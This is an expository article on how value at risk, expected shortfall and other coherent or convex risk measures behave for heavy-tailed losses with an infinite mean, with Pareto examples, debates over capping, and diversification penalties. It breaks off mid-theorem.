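# Quantile and range-based risk measures for losses with an infinite mean

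## Losses, quantiles and what an infinite mean is

A risk measure is a rule that turns the probability distribution of a loss into a single number, usually an amount of money. Banks and insurers use risk measures to decide how much capital to hold against bad outcomes, and regulators prescribe which measure they must use. The two most common are value at risk (VaR), a quantile of the loss distribution, and expected shortfall (ES), an average of the losses beyond that quantile. Basel II, an international accord on bank capital, and Solvency 2, the European Union's regime for insurers, both rest on VaR (Kratz 2013, *There is a VaR beyond usual approximations*). Many defend ES because, unlike VaR, it takes the size of the worst losses into account.

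Some loss distributions have tails so heavy that their mean is infinite. ES is then infinite too, at every confidence level. VaR stays finite, and so does range value at risk (RVaR), which averages the quantiles between two levels and leaves out the very worst outcomes. Analysts have fitted tails of this kind to earthquake, nuclear and cyber losses, among others, so the choice of risk measure matters in practice.

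### The exceedance curve

Let X be a loss whose size nobody knows in advance, counted as a positive number. Its distribution function F(x) gives the probability that X is at most x. The remainder, 1 − F(x), is the probability that X exceeds x, and its graph is the exceedance curve. For a confidence level p between 0 and 1,

VaR(p) = the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ p.

If the 99% VaR of a loss is $100 million, the chance of losing more than $100 million is at most 1%. VaR is one point on the exceedance curve.

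The mean depends on the whole curve. For a loss that is never negative, it equals the area underneath:

E[X] = ∫ P(X > x) dx, for x from 0 to ∞.

We can see why by splitting the loss into layers one dollar thick. The millionth dollar is lost only if the loss reaches $1 million, so its expected cost in dollars is the probability of that happening. Adding up the expected costs of all the layers gives the mean. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, price their contracts this way. If a reinsurer agrees to pay the part of each claim between $50 million and $80 million, *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) gives its expected payment per claim as the area under the exceedance curve between those two amounts.

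The mean is also the average of VaR(u) over all levels u from 0 to 1. ES takes the same average over the worst outcomes only:

ES(p) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from p to 1.

When the distribution has no jumps, ES(p) is the expected loss given that the loss exceeds VaR(p). It equals VaR(p) plus 1/(1 − p) times the area under the exceedance curve to the right of VaR(p). The rest of the discussion of infinite means depends on whether that area is finite.

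### Pareto losses

The Pareto distribution is the standard model of a heavy tail. It has a minimum m and a tail index α, and its exceedance curve is a power of x:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m.

A doubling of the threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^α, wherever on the curve one starts. A small α therefore means a heavy tail. Setting the right-hand side equal to 1 − p and solving for x gives the quantile:

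VaR(p) = m × (1 − p)^(−1/α).

VaR and ES are both finite for a loss with a minimum of $10 million and a tail index of 2. At 99% the formula gives 10 × 0.01^(−1/2) = 100, so VaR is $100 million. The area under the curve beyond $100 million is $1 million. Dividing that by 0.01 gives an average excess over VaR of $100 million, so ES is $200 million. The mean of the whole distribution is $20 million.

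For a general tail index α, the area up to a large amount B is m plus the integral of (m/x)^α from m to B. There are three cases, depending on α.

- If α is above 1, the integral approaches m/(α − 1) as B grows, and the mean is m × α/(α − 1).
- If α equals 1, the integral is m × ln(B/m), which grows slowly but without limit.
- If α is below 1, the integral is m/(1 − α) × [(B/m)^(1−α) − 1], which grows as a power of B.

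The mean is thus infinite whenever α is 1 or less, even though every individual loss is finite. The mean is the sum of the expected losses in each layer, and the probability of reaching higher layers falls too slowly for that sum to converge.

The running example from here on is a Pareto loss with the same $10 million minimum and a tail index of 0.8. Its median is about $24 million, its 99% VaR is $3.16 billion, its 99.5% VaR is $7.52 billion and its 99.9% VaR is $56.2 billion. These quantiles are all finite and the formula gives them exactly, but the mean and the ES are infinite.

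When losses have an infinite mean, their average never settles as more data are collected. The law of large numbers, which says that the average of many independent draws approaches the mean, still holds in the sense that the average goes to infinity. Kratz gives the limit theorem for how fast this happens. For α below 1, the sum of n independent Pareto losses grows in proportion to n^(1/α), so in the running example a typical average grows like n^0.25. With 10,000 times as many losses, the average would typically be about ten times as high.

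Real losses rarely follow a Pareto curve from the minimum up. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, therefore define a power-law tail more loosely, as P(X > x) = L(x)/x^α, where L is a factor that hardly changes when a large x is doubled. If α is below 1, the mean is infinite whatever L is. If α is exactly 1, whether the mean is infinite can depend on L. Such tails are expected because of a theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. For a large class of distributions, the distribution of a loss's excess over a high threshold approaches the generalized Pareto family as the threshold rises. The heavy-tailed members of that family have power-law tails, and those with a tail index of 1 or less have an infinite mean.

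### Two ordinary sources of infinite means

A simple construction can produce a distribution with an infinite mean. Chen and Wang's simplest example is 1/U, where U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The reciprocal exceeds x exactly when U is below 1/x, which has probability 1/x. So 1/U is a Pareto variable with minimum 1 and tail index 1, and its mean is infinite. Any ratio whose denominator can come close enough to zero, often enough, also has an infinite mean.

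The other example is the St. Petersburg lottery, which Nicolas Bernoulli devised in 1713. A player tosses a fair coin until the first tail and receives 2^n dollars if it comes on toss n. The chance of that payoff is 2^(−n), so each of the infinitely many possible payoffs adds one dollar to the mean, which is therefore infinite. Yet half of all games pay $2, so by the definition above the median is $2, and the 99% quantile is only $128. Chen and Wang observe that few people would pay more than $20 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people value the logarithm of money, which makes the value of the game finite, but a lottery with faster-growing prizes restores the paradox. For the bank that must pay the prizes, the lottery is an infinite-mean loss, and its quantiles describe what usually happens far better than its mean does.

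### Tails fitted to data

Chen and Wang collect fitted tail indices from many studies. The indices are 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.7 for some windstorm losses, 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses, and around 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. For banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud or failed systems, the estimates range from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight business lines. Six of the eight are below 1, but only two are significantly so at the 95% level.

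Tail estimates rest on few observations, so an index of 0.9 is hard to tell from one of 1.1. Albrecher and Beirlant discuss a set of large marine liability claims whose estimated index lies between about 0.9 and 1.25, depending on how many of the largest claims are used. They call the existence of the mean "questionable", which seems right.

The most recent evidence on cyber catastrophes also suggests an infinite mean, but it relies on more assumptions. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) extracted over 150 multi-victim events from insurance claims of 2020 to 2024. They found that the probability of an event falls five- to sevenfold for each tenfold increase in size. If this is the probability of exceeding a given size, the tail index is between 0.70 and 0.85. But the claims did not show full economic losses, so they measured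 size by a weighted count of victim organisations, and they claim only that a power law is plausible. By extrapolation, they estimate that an event with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion occurs about once in 206 years.

### The objection that the world is finite

The money in the world is finite, and any loss with an upper limit, however remote, has a finite mean. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) make this objection to infinite-mean models most forcefully in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*. They argue that a firm's loss cannot exceed its capitalization and that deaths in a war cannot exceed the world's population. If the limit lies far beyond anything on record, the data look just like data from an unlimited Pareto tail. An analyst could therefore estimate α below 1 and wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite.

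Chen and Wang accept the premise but reply that infinite-mean models fit the data better in many relevant situations, and that capping the model may give "varying or even misleading results". Following Benoit Mandelbrot, they also note that every sample has a finite average, so a finite sample average is no evidence of a finite mean, and that sample averages do not always converge as data accumulate. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, add that infinite-mean models gave the better overall fit in the examples they review, but concede that nobody can be sure such a model generated any real data set.

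The argument from fit is good against a model with a lighter tail. It has no force against a remote ceiling, since a Pareto loss and the same loss with a ceiling at $100 trillion have identical exceedance curves below the ceiling. The argument about caps has to carry the weight here, and the running example shows how much it can carry. Suppose that any loss above the ceiling counts as a loss equal to the ceiling. The formulas above then give:

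| Ceiling | Mean | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $460 million | $3.16 billion | $37 billion |
| $10 trillion | $752 million | $3.16 billion | $67 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1.22 billion | $3.16 billion | $113 billion |
| $1 quadrillion | $1.95 billion | $3.16 billion | $186 billion |

The ceiling makes ES finite, as the objection says. But when the mean is infinite without the ceiling, ES depends largely on where the ceiling is set, far above any observed loss. Two regulators who agreed on all the data could still disagree about ES by a factor of five. VaR does not change with the ceiling. When the mean is already finite, the ceiling hardly matters. For the Pareto loss with tail index 2, a ceiling of $100 trillion lowers the 99% ES of $200 million by about $100.

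The mean also depends on how the tail is cut. Taleb and Cirillo distinguish three methods: discarding everything above the ceiling and rescaling the rest; piling the excess probability up at the ceiling, as in the table; and, as they recommend, compressing the tail smoothly towards the ceiling. With a $100 trillion ceiling, these give the running example a mean of about $965 million, $1.22 billion and $1.11 billion respectively. The choice of method changes the mean less than moving the ceiling does, but observed losses give no guidance on which method to use. The recommended method yields a "shadow mean" that is not visible in the raw data, and it is a sensible way to obtain one if the ceiling is known.

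Chen and colleagues criticise both capping and tapering (attaching a lighter tail far out) because the results vary greatly with the method. They also prove that a high enough cap does not change the odd behaviour of portfolios of infinite-mean losses at confidence levels below the cap. A modeller who caps the model and returns to the usual rules of risk management may therefore make mistakes even though every mean is now finite.

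A ceiling can still be legitimate. The uncapped running example gives a loss above $100 trillion a probability of about 1 in 400,000, which is absurd for most firms or events. Albrecher and Beirlant describe cases in which the limit is visible in the data. Annual flood losses in Germany from 1980 to 2013, as a share of the value of the building stock, follow a Pareto line until they bend below it among the largest 15 observations. A truncated model puts the upper limit at 0.28% of the building stock. They also give a statistical test for whether a sample shows such a limit. Where the data bend like this, or a contract fixes the most that anyone must pay, the modeller knows the ceiling and should use it. Where the largest recorded losses still lie on the line, the mean of the capped model depends mostly on the modeller's guess about losses that nobody has seen.

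## Why expected shortfall and every coherent measure become infinite

VaR at level p is the height at u = p of the quantile curve, the graph of VaR(u) against u. This height is finite for any p below 1, because a loss that is always finite stays below some finite amount with probability at least p. ES is the average height of the curve from p to 1. If the loss has no upper limit, the curve rises without bound as u approaches 1, and the average is finite only if the curve rises slowly enough. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, therefore defines VaR for every random variable but ES only for those with a finite expected loss.

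### The integral up to level 1

For a Pareto loss we can follow the average as it builds up. The quantiles between p and a higher level q contribute to ES(p) the amount

Expected shortfall at level p is the average of the quantiles above p. For a Pareto loss with minimum m and tail index α < 1, the quantile at level u is m(1 − u)^(−1/α), and integrating from p to a level q < 1 gives 1/(1 − p) × ∫ₚ^q m(1 − u)^(−1/α) du = m/(1 − p) × α/(1 − α) × [(1 − q)^(1−1/α) − (1 − p)^(1−1/α)]. Because the exponent 1 − 1/α is negative, (1 − q)^(1−1/α) grows without limit as q approaches 1, so expected shortfall is infinite at every level p < 1.

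ES(p) is the limit of this amount as q approaches 1. Like the mean, it is finite only if α is above 1, because the exponent 1 − 1/α must be positive for the term in 1 − q to shrink to zero. At α = 1 the formula becomes m/(1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The next table splits the 99% ES of three Pareto losses, each with a minimum of $10 million, into the contributions from successive ranges of levels.

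| Levels | Tail index 2 | Tail index 1 | Tail index 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 99.9% | $137 million | $2.3 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | $43 million | $2.3 billion | $17.5 billion |
| 99.99% to 99.999% | $14 million | $2.3 billion | $31.1 billion |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | $4 million | $2.3 billion | $55.4 billion |
| All higher levels | $2 million | infinite | infinite |

Each range is a tenth as wide as the one above it. With a tail index of 2, the contribution falls by about two thirds at each step, and the total converges to $200 million. With a tail index of 0.8, the contribution grows by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.78, at each step, so the total is infinite. Raising the confidence level does not make ES finite. ES at 99.99% leaves out the top two rows, whose contributions are finite, and keeps the rows whose sum is infinite.

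ES therefore cannot rank losses of this kind. A Pareto loss with tail index 0.8 and a minimum of $10 has a 99% VaR of $3,160, a millionth of the VaR in the running example, yet both losses have infinite ES. In *VaR at Its Extremes*, Mohammed counts VaR's ability to rank exposures when ES is infinite for all of them as a structural advantage.

### A computed expected shortfall is always finite

The usual estimate of the 99% ES averages the worst 1% of n recorded losses, so it is always finite, even when the true ES is infinite. But the estimate depends on n. The largest of n losses typically lies near the quantile at level 1 − 1/n, and the sample holds almost no information about the quantile curve beyond that point, so the estimate behaves like an integral that stops near 1 − 1/n. Putting q = 1 − 1/n into the formula above gives a term that grows like n^(1/α − 1), which is n^0.25 for the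 running example.

Each tenfold increase in data thus multiplies the estimate by about 1.78 in the long run. Growth is a little faster at ordinary sample sizes, because the formula also subtracts a constant that matters less as n grows. For the running example, the median estimated 99% ES is roughly $45 billion from 10,000 losses, $90 billion from 100,000 and $175 billion from a million, by numerical approximation. Two insurers with identical risks but loss records of different lengths would report very different figures, and the insurer with the longer record would have to hold more capital.

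The estimates also vary widely around these medians. With 10,000 losses, the worst 1% are 100 losses, and in one sample out of twenty the largest of them exceeds $41 trillion. That loss alone adds more than $400 billion to the computed ES. Averaging over many samples does not remove the scatter, because for every n the largest loss in a sample has an infinite mean, and so does the estimate.

Simulation has the same problem. Even when the analyst knows the distribution exactly, estimating ES from random draws relies on the law of large numbers, and Chen and Wang warn that such Monte Carlo methods fail for infinite-mean models. The estimate then depends on the number of draws. Chen and Wang give a similar warning about a popular graphical check of tail models, in which the analyst plots the average excess over a threshold against the threshold and looks for a straight line. When the mean is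 infinite, the plot still shows finite points, but the function they are supposed to estimate is infinite at every threshold.

### The four axioms of coherence

Would another measure with the desirable properties of ES stay finite? Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath published the most influential list of such properties in 1999. Their starting point, as *Beyond cash-additive risk measures* (2012) describes it, is that an institution is adequately capitalised if its future net worth belongs to a set of acceptable positions. The risk measure ρ(X) is then the smallest amount of cash that makes a position with loss X acceptable. A measure is coherent if it satisfies the following four axioms, stated here with losses as positive numbers.

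- Monotonicity: if X is at most Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). A position that never loses more than another should not need more capital.
- Cash additivity: ρ(X + a) = ρ(X) + a for any fixed amount a. A certain extra loss of $1 million needs an extra $1 million of capital. This axiom makes ρ an amount of money, since a firm that has set aside ρ(X) needs nothing further.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for λ ≥ 0. Holding twice the same position brings no diversification and needs twice the capital.
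- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). A merger should not create a need for extra capital.

Subadditivity matters most in practice. Tasche notes that without it, a large firm may have an incentive to split into two smaller ones. He also proves that, under mild smoothness conditions, subadditivity is equivalent to a guarantee that a unit's share of the firm's total capital never exceeds the capital the unit would need on its own. VaR satisfies the other three axioms for every distribution but can violate subadditivity.

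Later authors relaxed the coherence axioms because the cost of selling a position can grow faster than its size. A convex risk measure keeps monotonicity and cash additivity but replaces the other two axioms with the weaker requirement that ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for λ between 0 and 1. Every coherent measure is convex. A measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the probability distribution of the loss. Tasche describes this roughly as being able to estimate the measure from statistical observations alone. VaR and ES are both law-invariant.

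### What the case for expected shortfall assumes

Tasche presents ES as a convincing alternative to VaR and gives most of the usual reasons for preferring it. Balbás, Blanco and Garrido (2014), in *Measuring Risk When Expected Losses Are Unbounded*, add that ES is consistent with second-order stochastic dominance, which ranks losses as all risk-averse people would, and that analysts can minimise it by linear programming. All of these reasons assume a finite mean. Without one, some of the statements remain formally true but no longer help anyone set capital.

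| Reason for preferring ES | What remains when the mean is infinite |
|---|---|
| It grows with the size of the losses beyond VaR | Every infinite-mean loss has the same value |
| It is subadditive for all losses | The inequality holds only in the form ∞ ≤ ∞ |
| The sum of the separate ES figures is the worst possible ES of the total, however the losses depend on each other | The worst possible ES is infinite |
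| It is the smallest coherent, law-invariant measure that is never below VaR | True, but all such measures are infinite |
| Firms can minimise it with standard software | Every portfolio that includes a share of the loss has the same value |
| It agrees with the choices of risk-averse people | Their expected disutility is infinite as well |

The criticisms of VaR that led people to adopt ES apply whether or not the mean is finite. One of the main criticisms that Tasche reports is that a light-tailed loss and a heavy-tailed loss can have the same VaR. When the mean is infinite, ES no longer solves this problem because it is infinite too.

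### Every law-invariant convex measure is at least the mean

The fourth row of the table rests on a general fact. If ρ is convex, law-invariant and gives zero to a position with no losses, then ρ(X) is at least the expected value of X. A small example shows most of the proof. Suppose that a loss is $0, $30 million or $90 million in three equally likely outcomes. Shifting the amounts by one outcome gives a loss of $30 million, $90 million or $0, and shifting them again gives $90 million, $0 or $30 million. The three losses have the same distribution, so they have the same measure by law invariance. Their average is $40 million in every outcome, and by cash additivity the measure of a certain loss of $40 million is $40 million. By convexity, the measure of the average is at most the average of the three measures, which equals the measure of the original loss. The original loss therefore has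 a measure of at least $40 million, its mean.

The same shifting works for any number of equally likely outcomes. For a general loss with an upper limit, we can divide the probability scale into n equal steps and replace the loss within each step by its smallest value there. The rounded-down loss has n equally likely values and never exceeds the original. By monotonicity, the measure of the original loss is at least the mean of the rounded-down loss, which approaches the mean of the original as n grows.

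Now take a loss X with an infinite mean and cap it at an amount B. Since the capped loss never exceeds X, monotonicity gives

ρ(X) ≥ ρ(min(X, B)) ≥ E[min(X, B)].

The right-hand side is the area under the exceedance curve up to B, which grows without bound as B increases. Since ρ(X) is at least this large for every B, it is infinite.

VaR stays finite because it is not convex, and it can be lower than the mean. For example, a loss of $1 billion with probability 0.5% has a mean of $5 million and a 99% VaR of zero.

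The argument covers measures that look quite different from ES. An expectile at level p, for p of at least one half, is the amount e at which the upside and downside deviations balance:

p × E[max(X − e, 0)] = (1 − p) × E[max(e − X, 0)].

Expectiles are coherent and law-invariant, and statisticians like them because a scoring rule can rank forecasts of them. The p-expectile of a loss X is the amount e that solves p E[(X − e)₊] = (1 − p) E[(e − X)₊]. If X is positive with an infinite mean, the left-hand side is infinite for every e and the right-hand side is at most (1 − p)e, so no finite e solves the equation. Spectral risk measures, which average quantiles with weights that never fall as losses get worse, are also infinite. Some convex measures are infinite even when the mean is finite. The entropic measure, which takes the logarithm of the expected value of exp(θX) and divides it by θ,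 is infinite for every Pareto loss, including those with a tail index of 2.

### The natural domain of law-invariant measures

These measures are infinite for losses with an infinite mean, and Filipović and Svindland (2008) concluded in *The Canonical Model Space for Law-invariant Convex Risk Measures is L1* that losses with a finite mean are the right collection on which to define them. L1 denotes the random variables with a finite mean, which mathematicians call integrable. The theory of convex measures was first developed for bounded losses, and authors who wanted to include, say, normally distributed risks usually chose a collection on which their preferred measure stayed finite. Filipović and Svindland instead chose the largest workable collection first.

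They proved that every law-invariant convex measure on bounded losses has exactly one closed extension to integrable losses. Closed means, roughly, that if a sequence of losses converges to X, the measure of X is no higher than the limit of their measures. The proof divides the outcomes into finitely many cells and replaces the loss X in each cell by its average there. Averaging within cells never raises a law-invariant convex measure, so the averaged losses never have a higher value than X. As the cells become finer, the averaged losses converge to X, and closedness ensures that their values do not stay below the value of X. The averaged losses are bounded, so the measure's values on bounded losses determine its value at X.

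The averaging step of the proof requires a finite mean. If X has an infinite mean, at least one cell has an infinite average however finely one divides the outcomes, so the approximating losses do not exist.

The closedness condition also matters. Filipović and Svindland give an example of a measure that fails it, which equals the expected loss when losses have an upper limit and is infinite otherwise. This measure agrees with the mean on bounded losses but differs from it on every unbounded loss.

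Liebrich and Svindland (2017) explain in *Model Spaces for Risk Measures* why the collection of all random variables is generally too large a domain for risk measures. A measure that aggregates over outcomes needs some kind of integral, which may not exist for every random variable. The collection also lacks the geometry that optimisation methods rely on. Authors who favour it, or who favour bounded losses, usually do so because membership then hardly depends on the probabilities, about which people may disagree. Liebrich and Svindland reply that this matters little for a law-invariant measure, since anyone who uses one has already settled on a probability model.

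### Measures that are not law-invariant

A coherent measure can be finite for the running example if it need not be law-invariant. Delbaen (2000), in *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, shows that a coherent measure of bounded losses, under a mild continuity condition, is the largest expected loss over some set of probability measures, which can be thought of as scenarios. A regulator could choose scenarios that give zero probability to all outcomes where the running example exceeds $1 billion. The resulting measure would be coherent and finite for that loss, but it would be of little use because it would ignore exactly the outcomes that matter.

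Such a measure still fails for other losses with the same distribution. Let ρ be any coherent measure, and assume that the probability space is atomless, meaning that one can split every event into two halves of equal probability. Consider a contract under which the firm loses $1 if a given event happens.

We split all outcomes into two equally likely halves and take, for each half, a contract that loses $1 if the outcome falls in it. Together the two contracts lose exactly $1, and the measure of a certain $1 loss is $1. By subadditivity, at least one of the contracts has a measure of 50 cents or more. We split that contract's half into two equally likely parts and keep the part whose contract has the larger measure, which must be at least 25 cents. After n splits, we have an event with probability 2^(−n) whose contract has a measure of at least 2^(−n) dollars.

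We can construct a loss that has the same distribution as the running example and takes its worst values on these shrinking events. On the event from step n, the loss is at least VaR(1 − 2^(−n)), which is $10 million × 2^(1.25n). By monotonicity and homogeneity, the measure of the loss is at least 2^(−n) times that amount, or $10 million × 2^(0.25n). This bound grows without limit as n increases, so the measure is infinite.

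Delbaen had reached a similar conclusion more abstractly, proving that on an atomless space no coherent measure is finite for every random variable. He bounds the measure from below by a linear function, then applies a classical theorem that the only such function on the set of all random variables is zero. Since VaR is finite for every random variable and satisfies the other axioms, the theorem implies, without any counterexample, that VaR is not subadditive.

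Restricting a coherent measure to a smaller collection of losses usually doesn't make it finite if the collection includes infinite-mean losses. In *Risk Measures for Non‐Integrable Random Variables*, Delbaen (2009) proved that if a coherent measure takes only real values on a solid, rearrangement-invariant collection, every loss in the collection has a finite mean. A collection is solid if, whenever it contains a loss, it also contains every loss that is smaller in absolute size, and rearrangement-invariant if, whenever it contains a loss, it also contains every loss with the same distribution. Delbaen's example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tail index 1. Any coherent measure defined for Cauchy losses must be infinite for some of them.

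The two properties are hard to reject in regulation. A rule that applies to a loss should also apply to smaller ones. A supervisor who applies the rule to one firm's Pareto loss has no reason to exclude another firm's loss with the same distribution.

### Infinity as a verdict

Delbaen responded in 2000 by letting the measure take the value infinity. ρ(X) is the capital that makes a position X acceptable, and if X is bad enough, perhaps no amount of capital would be enough. He compares such a position to "a risk that cannot be insured". Tasche likewise interprets an infinite value to mean that an investor must not take the risk. With this convention, the four axioms and ES make sense for every loss.

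Both authors exclude the value minus infinity, which would allow a firm to withdraw any amount of capital without danger. Excluding it takes some care when gains can have an infinite mean. Delbaen caps the gains, computes the measure, and then lets the cap rise. Liebrich and Svindland found cases in which lifting the caps on gains and losses in the opposite order gives a different value. Delbaen also proves that his procedure never yields minus infinity if and only if, for every sufficiently rare event, at least one of the scenarios behind the measure gives that event probability zero.

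ES passes this test. At 99%, its scenarios are all the probability measures that make no event more than 100 times as likely as it was, so a scenario can put all its probability on the worst 1% of outcomes. The plain mean fails because, under it, a St. Petersburg lottery ticket would justify withdrawing unlimited capital. ES can therefore be finite when expected gains are infinite, but not when expected losses are infinite.

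Assigning infinite risk to a loss is logically consistent but very crude, because it doesn't distinguish small positions from large ones. By homogeneity, if a loss is unacceptable, so is a thousandth of it, and an infinite-mean Pareto loss is unacceptable even if its minimum is $10. A regulator who applied this literally would have to forbid insurers from taking uncapped shares of nuclear or cyber risks, for which analysts have fitted tail indices below 1. An insurer could take on such a risk only under a contract that limits its loss.

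Whether ES is finite also depends on whether the tail index is above 1, which is hard to determine from data. For a Pareto loss with a minimum of $10 million, the 99% ES is $7.2 billion if the tail index is 1.1 and infinite if it is 0.9. The 99% VaR rises only from $660 million to $1.67 billion. A regulator who set capital by ES would often not know whether the requirement was $7.2 billion or infinite.

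Chen and Wang suggest a way to compare losses that are all infinite by this standard. Economists who study growth over unlimited time use an "overtaking criterion", which compares two infinite totals through their running difference. For losses, one integrates the difference between the two quantile curves instead of subtracting one infinite integral from another. Someone who simply wants small losses prefers X to Y if

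∫ [VaR_X(u) − VaR_Y(u)] du < 0, for u from 0 to 1.

The criterion then ranks the running example as better than the same loss with a minimum of $12 million, as it should. A risk-averse person applies a disutility function to the quantiles before taking the difference. The criterion ranks losses but does not give an amount of money, so it cannot set a capital requirement.

### Finite values for a short list of heavy-tailed losses

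Balbás, Blanco and Garrido look for finite values by avoiding the collections of losses that Delbaen's 2009 theorem covers. They observe that a firm usually faces only a few risks with an infinite mean, perhaps just one. So they start with a measure such as ES for ordinary losses and a short list of heavy-tailed losses to which the firm assigns finite values by other means, such as VaR. They prove that there is a continuous, subadditive, positively homogeneous and cash-additive measure that agrees with the starting measure and the assigned values, and covers every combination of ordinary and listed losses.

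The construction replaces a heavy-tailed loss W with a stand-in S that has a finite mean. It then measures the risk of a portfolio of an ordinary loss Y and x units of W as ES(Y + xS). In the simplest case, the ES of S equals the VaR of W, both when the firm bears the loss and when it holds the opposite position. In the running example at 99%, any S works if its worst 1% of outcomes average $3.16 billion and its mildest 1% average $10.1 million. If the stand-in's ES does not match the VaR of W in both positions, the formula rescales S and adds a constant. With several heavy-tailed losses, the construction replaces each one in the same way.

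The new measure is appealing in practice because it has a closed formula, and since it is convex and continuous, firms can use it in standard methods for choosing portfolios or reinsurance. Balbás and colleagues also take a pricing rule in which an insurer charges the expected claim plus a percentage, and extend it to claims with an infinite expected value.

The measure has considerable limitations. It covers only the listed losses and their combinations with ordinary ones, so a new heavy-tailed risk needs a new stand-in. It is also not unique, because the conditions on S leave open what happens in the middle 98% of outcomes and how S depends on the firm's other losses. Different choices can give different capital requirements for a mixed portfolio. Balbás and colleagues recommend choosing S so that the measure's values for selected portfolios equal their VaR, which is a reasonable convention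 but cannot be confirmed with data.

Losing monotonicity is more serious. Their theorem does not include this property, and the argument with the capped loss shows that it fails. Suppose a firm uses 99% VaR for the running example, which gives $3.16 billion, and ES for everything with a finite mean. If a contract limits the loss to $1 trillion, the capped loss has a finite mean and a 99% ES of $37 billion. The firm would then need almost twelve times as much capital, although the limit can only reduce what it pays. It could cut its requirement by $34 billion by cancelling the limit.

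Choosing a different finite value for the uncapped loss would not fix this, because the values for capped losses grow without bound as the cap rises and eventually exceed it. Kupper and Svindland, whom Balbás and colleagues cite, keep subadditivity for heavy-tailed losses but give up continuity. VaR keeps monotonicity but gives up subadditivity, and a regulator can probably accept that more easily than a rule that lowers a firm's measured risk when it removes a limit on its losses.

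## Diversification when the mean is infinite

VaR stays finite when the mean is infinite, but it is not subadditive, which many critics regard as its main defect. A regulator who sets capital by VaR may require more from one firm that holds several risks than from separate firms, combined, that each hold one of them. Whether this is a defect depends on whether spreading the risks makes the firm safer.

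In the usual examples, critics of VaR are right that it penalizes diversification that reduces risk. Suppose that each of three loans has a 0.5% chance of costing a bank $1 billion, independently of the others. The 99% VaR of each loan is zero, because the chance of default is below 1%. The chance that at least one of the three defaults is about 1.5%, so their combined VaR is $1 billion. Yet a bank that swaps one whole loan for a third of each cuts its chance of losing more than $500 million from 0.5% to less than 0.01%. ES reflects the improvement, since the separate figures for the three loans add up to $1.5 billion, while the ES of the three together is about $1 billion.

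Failures of subadditivity are also very common. Mohammed proves that, for non-negative losses, the VaR of the total exceeds the sum of the VaRs at one level or more unless the losses are comonotonic, meaning that they all rise and fall together as functions of one common factor. For comonotonic losses, the VaR of the total equals the sum of the VaRs. Two independent Pareto losses with tail index 2 and a minimum of $10 million have a combined median of about $31 million, against $28 million for the two medians added. At the 99% level that regulators use, their combined VaR is $161 million, against $200 million for the two VaRs added. When the mean is infinite, pooling can increase VaR at every level.

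### Two losses with tail index 1/2

The case of two independent Pareto losses with tail index 1/2 and minimum 1 has an exact solution. Each loss exceeds x with probability 1/√x. The total exceeds x if the first loss exceeds x − 1, since the second is at least 1. Otherwise the first loss takes some value y up to x − 1, and the second must exceed x − y. Adding up these possibilities gives

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) = 1/√(x − 1) + ∫ ½ y^(−3/2) (x − y)^(−1/2) dy, for y from 1 to x − 1,

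which simplifies to

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) = 2√(x − 1)/x, for x ≥ 2.

Setting this equal to 0.01 gives a 99% VaR of 39,999 for the total. Each loss has a VaR of 10,000, so the sum of the two VaRs is 20,000. At level p, the ratio of the VaR of the total to the sum of the VaRs is 1 + √(p(2 − p)). The ratio is above 1 for every p, equals 1.87 at the median and approaches 2 as p approaches 1.

We can also compare the total with twice a single loss of the same kind. The doubled loss exceeds x with probability √(2/x), which is smaller than the total's probability of 2√(x − 1)/x for every x above 2. Someone who must bear two units of exposure is therefore more likely to lose over any given amount above 2 by holding two independent losses than by holding two units of the same loss. According to Vincent (2026), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, Paul Embrechts and co-authors proved this result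 for this tail index in 2002.

### The penalty for n losses

For other tail indices we can find the size of the penalty at high confidence levels. A very large total of independent heavy-tailed losses nearly always comes from one very large loss, so the chance that n losses add up to more than x is close to n times the chance that a single loss exceeds x. The VaR of the total at level p is therefore close to the VaR of a single loss at level 1 − (1 − p)/n. For Pareto losses this is n^(1/α) × VaR(p), while the separate VaRs add up to n × VaR(p). The ratio is

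VaR(p) of the total / sum of the VaR(p) → n^(1/α − 1), as p approaches 1.

| Tail index | 2 losses | 10 losses | 100 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.78 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

For ten independent copies of the running example, the formula gives a combined 99% VaR of $56.2 billion, which equals the 99.9% VaR of a single copy. The ten separate 99% VaRs add up to $31.6 billion, so the ratio of the combined VaR to the sum is 1.78. A more exact numerical approximation gives about $57.7 billion, a ratio of 1.82. The limit is less accurate for lighter tails. With a tail index of 2, the limit for two losses is 0.71, but the true ratio at 99% is 0.81. With a tail index of 1, the limit is 1, but two losses with a minimum of $10 million have a combined 99% VaR of $2.05 billion, compared with $2 billion for the sum of their separate VaRs.

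Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large events, has long had results of this kind. They apply to levels close to 1 and do not establish what happens at 90% or 99%.

### The dominance theorem

Chen, Embrechts and Wang build their work on risk exchange on a theorem of their own that settles the matter for all levels at once. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent Pareto losses with the same minimum and the same tail index of 1 or less, and let θ₁, …, θₙ be non-negative weights that add up to 1. For every threshold t,

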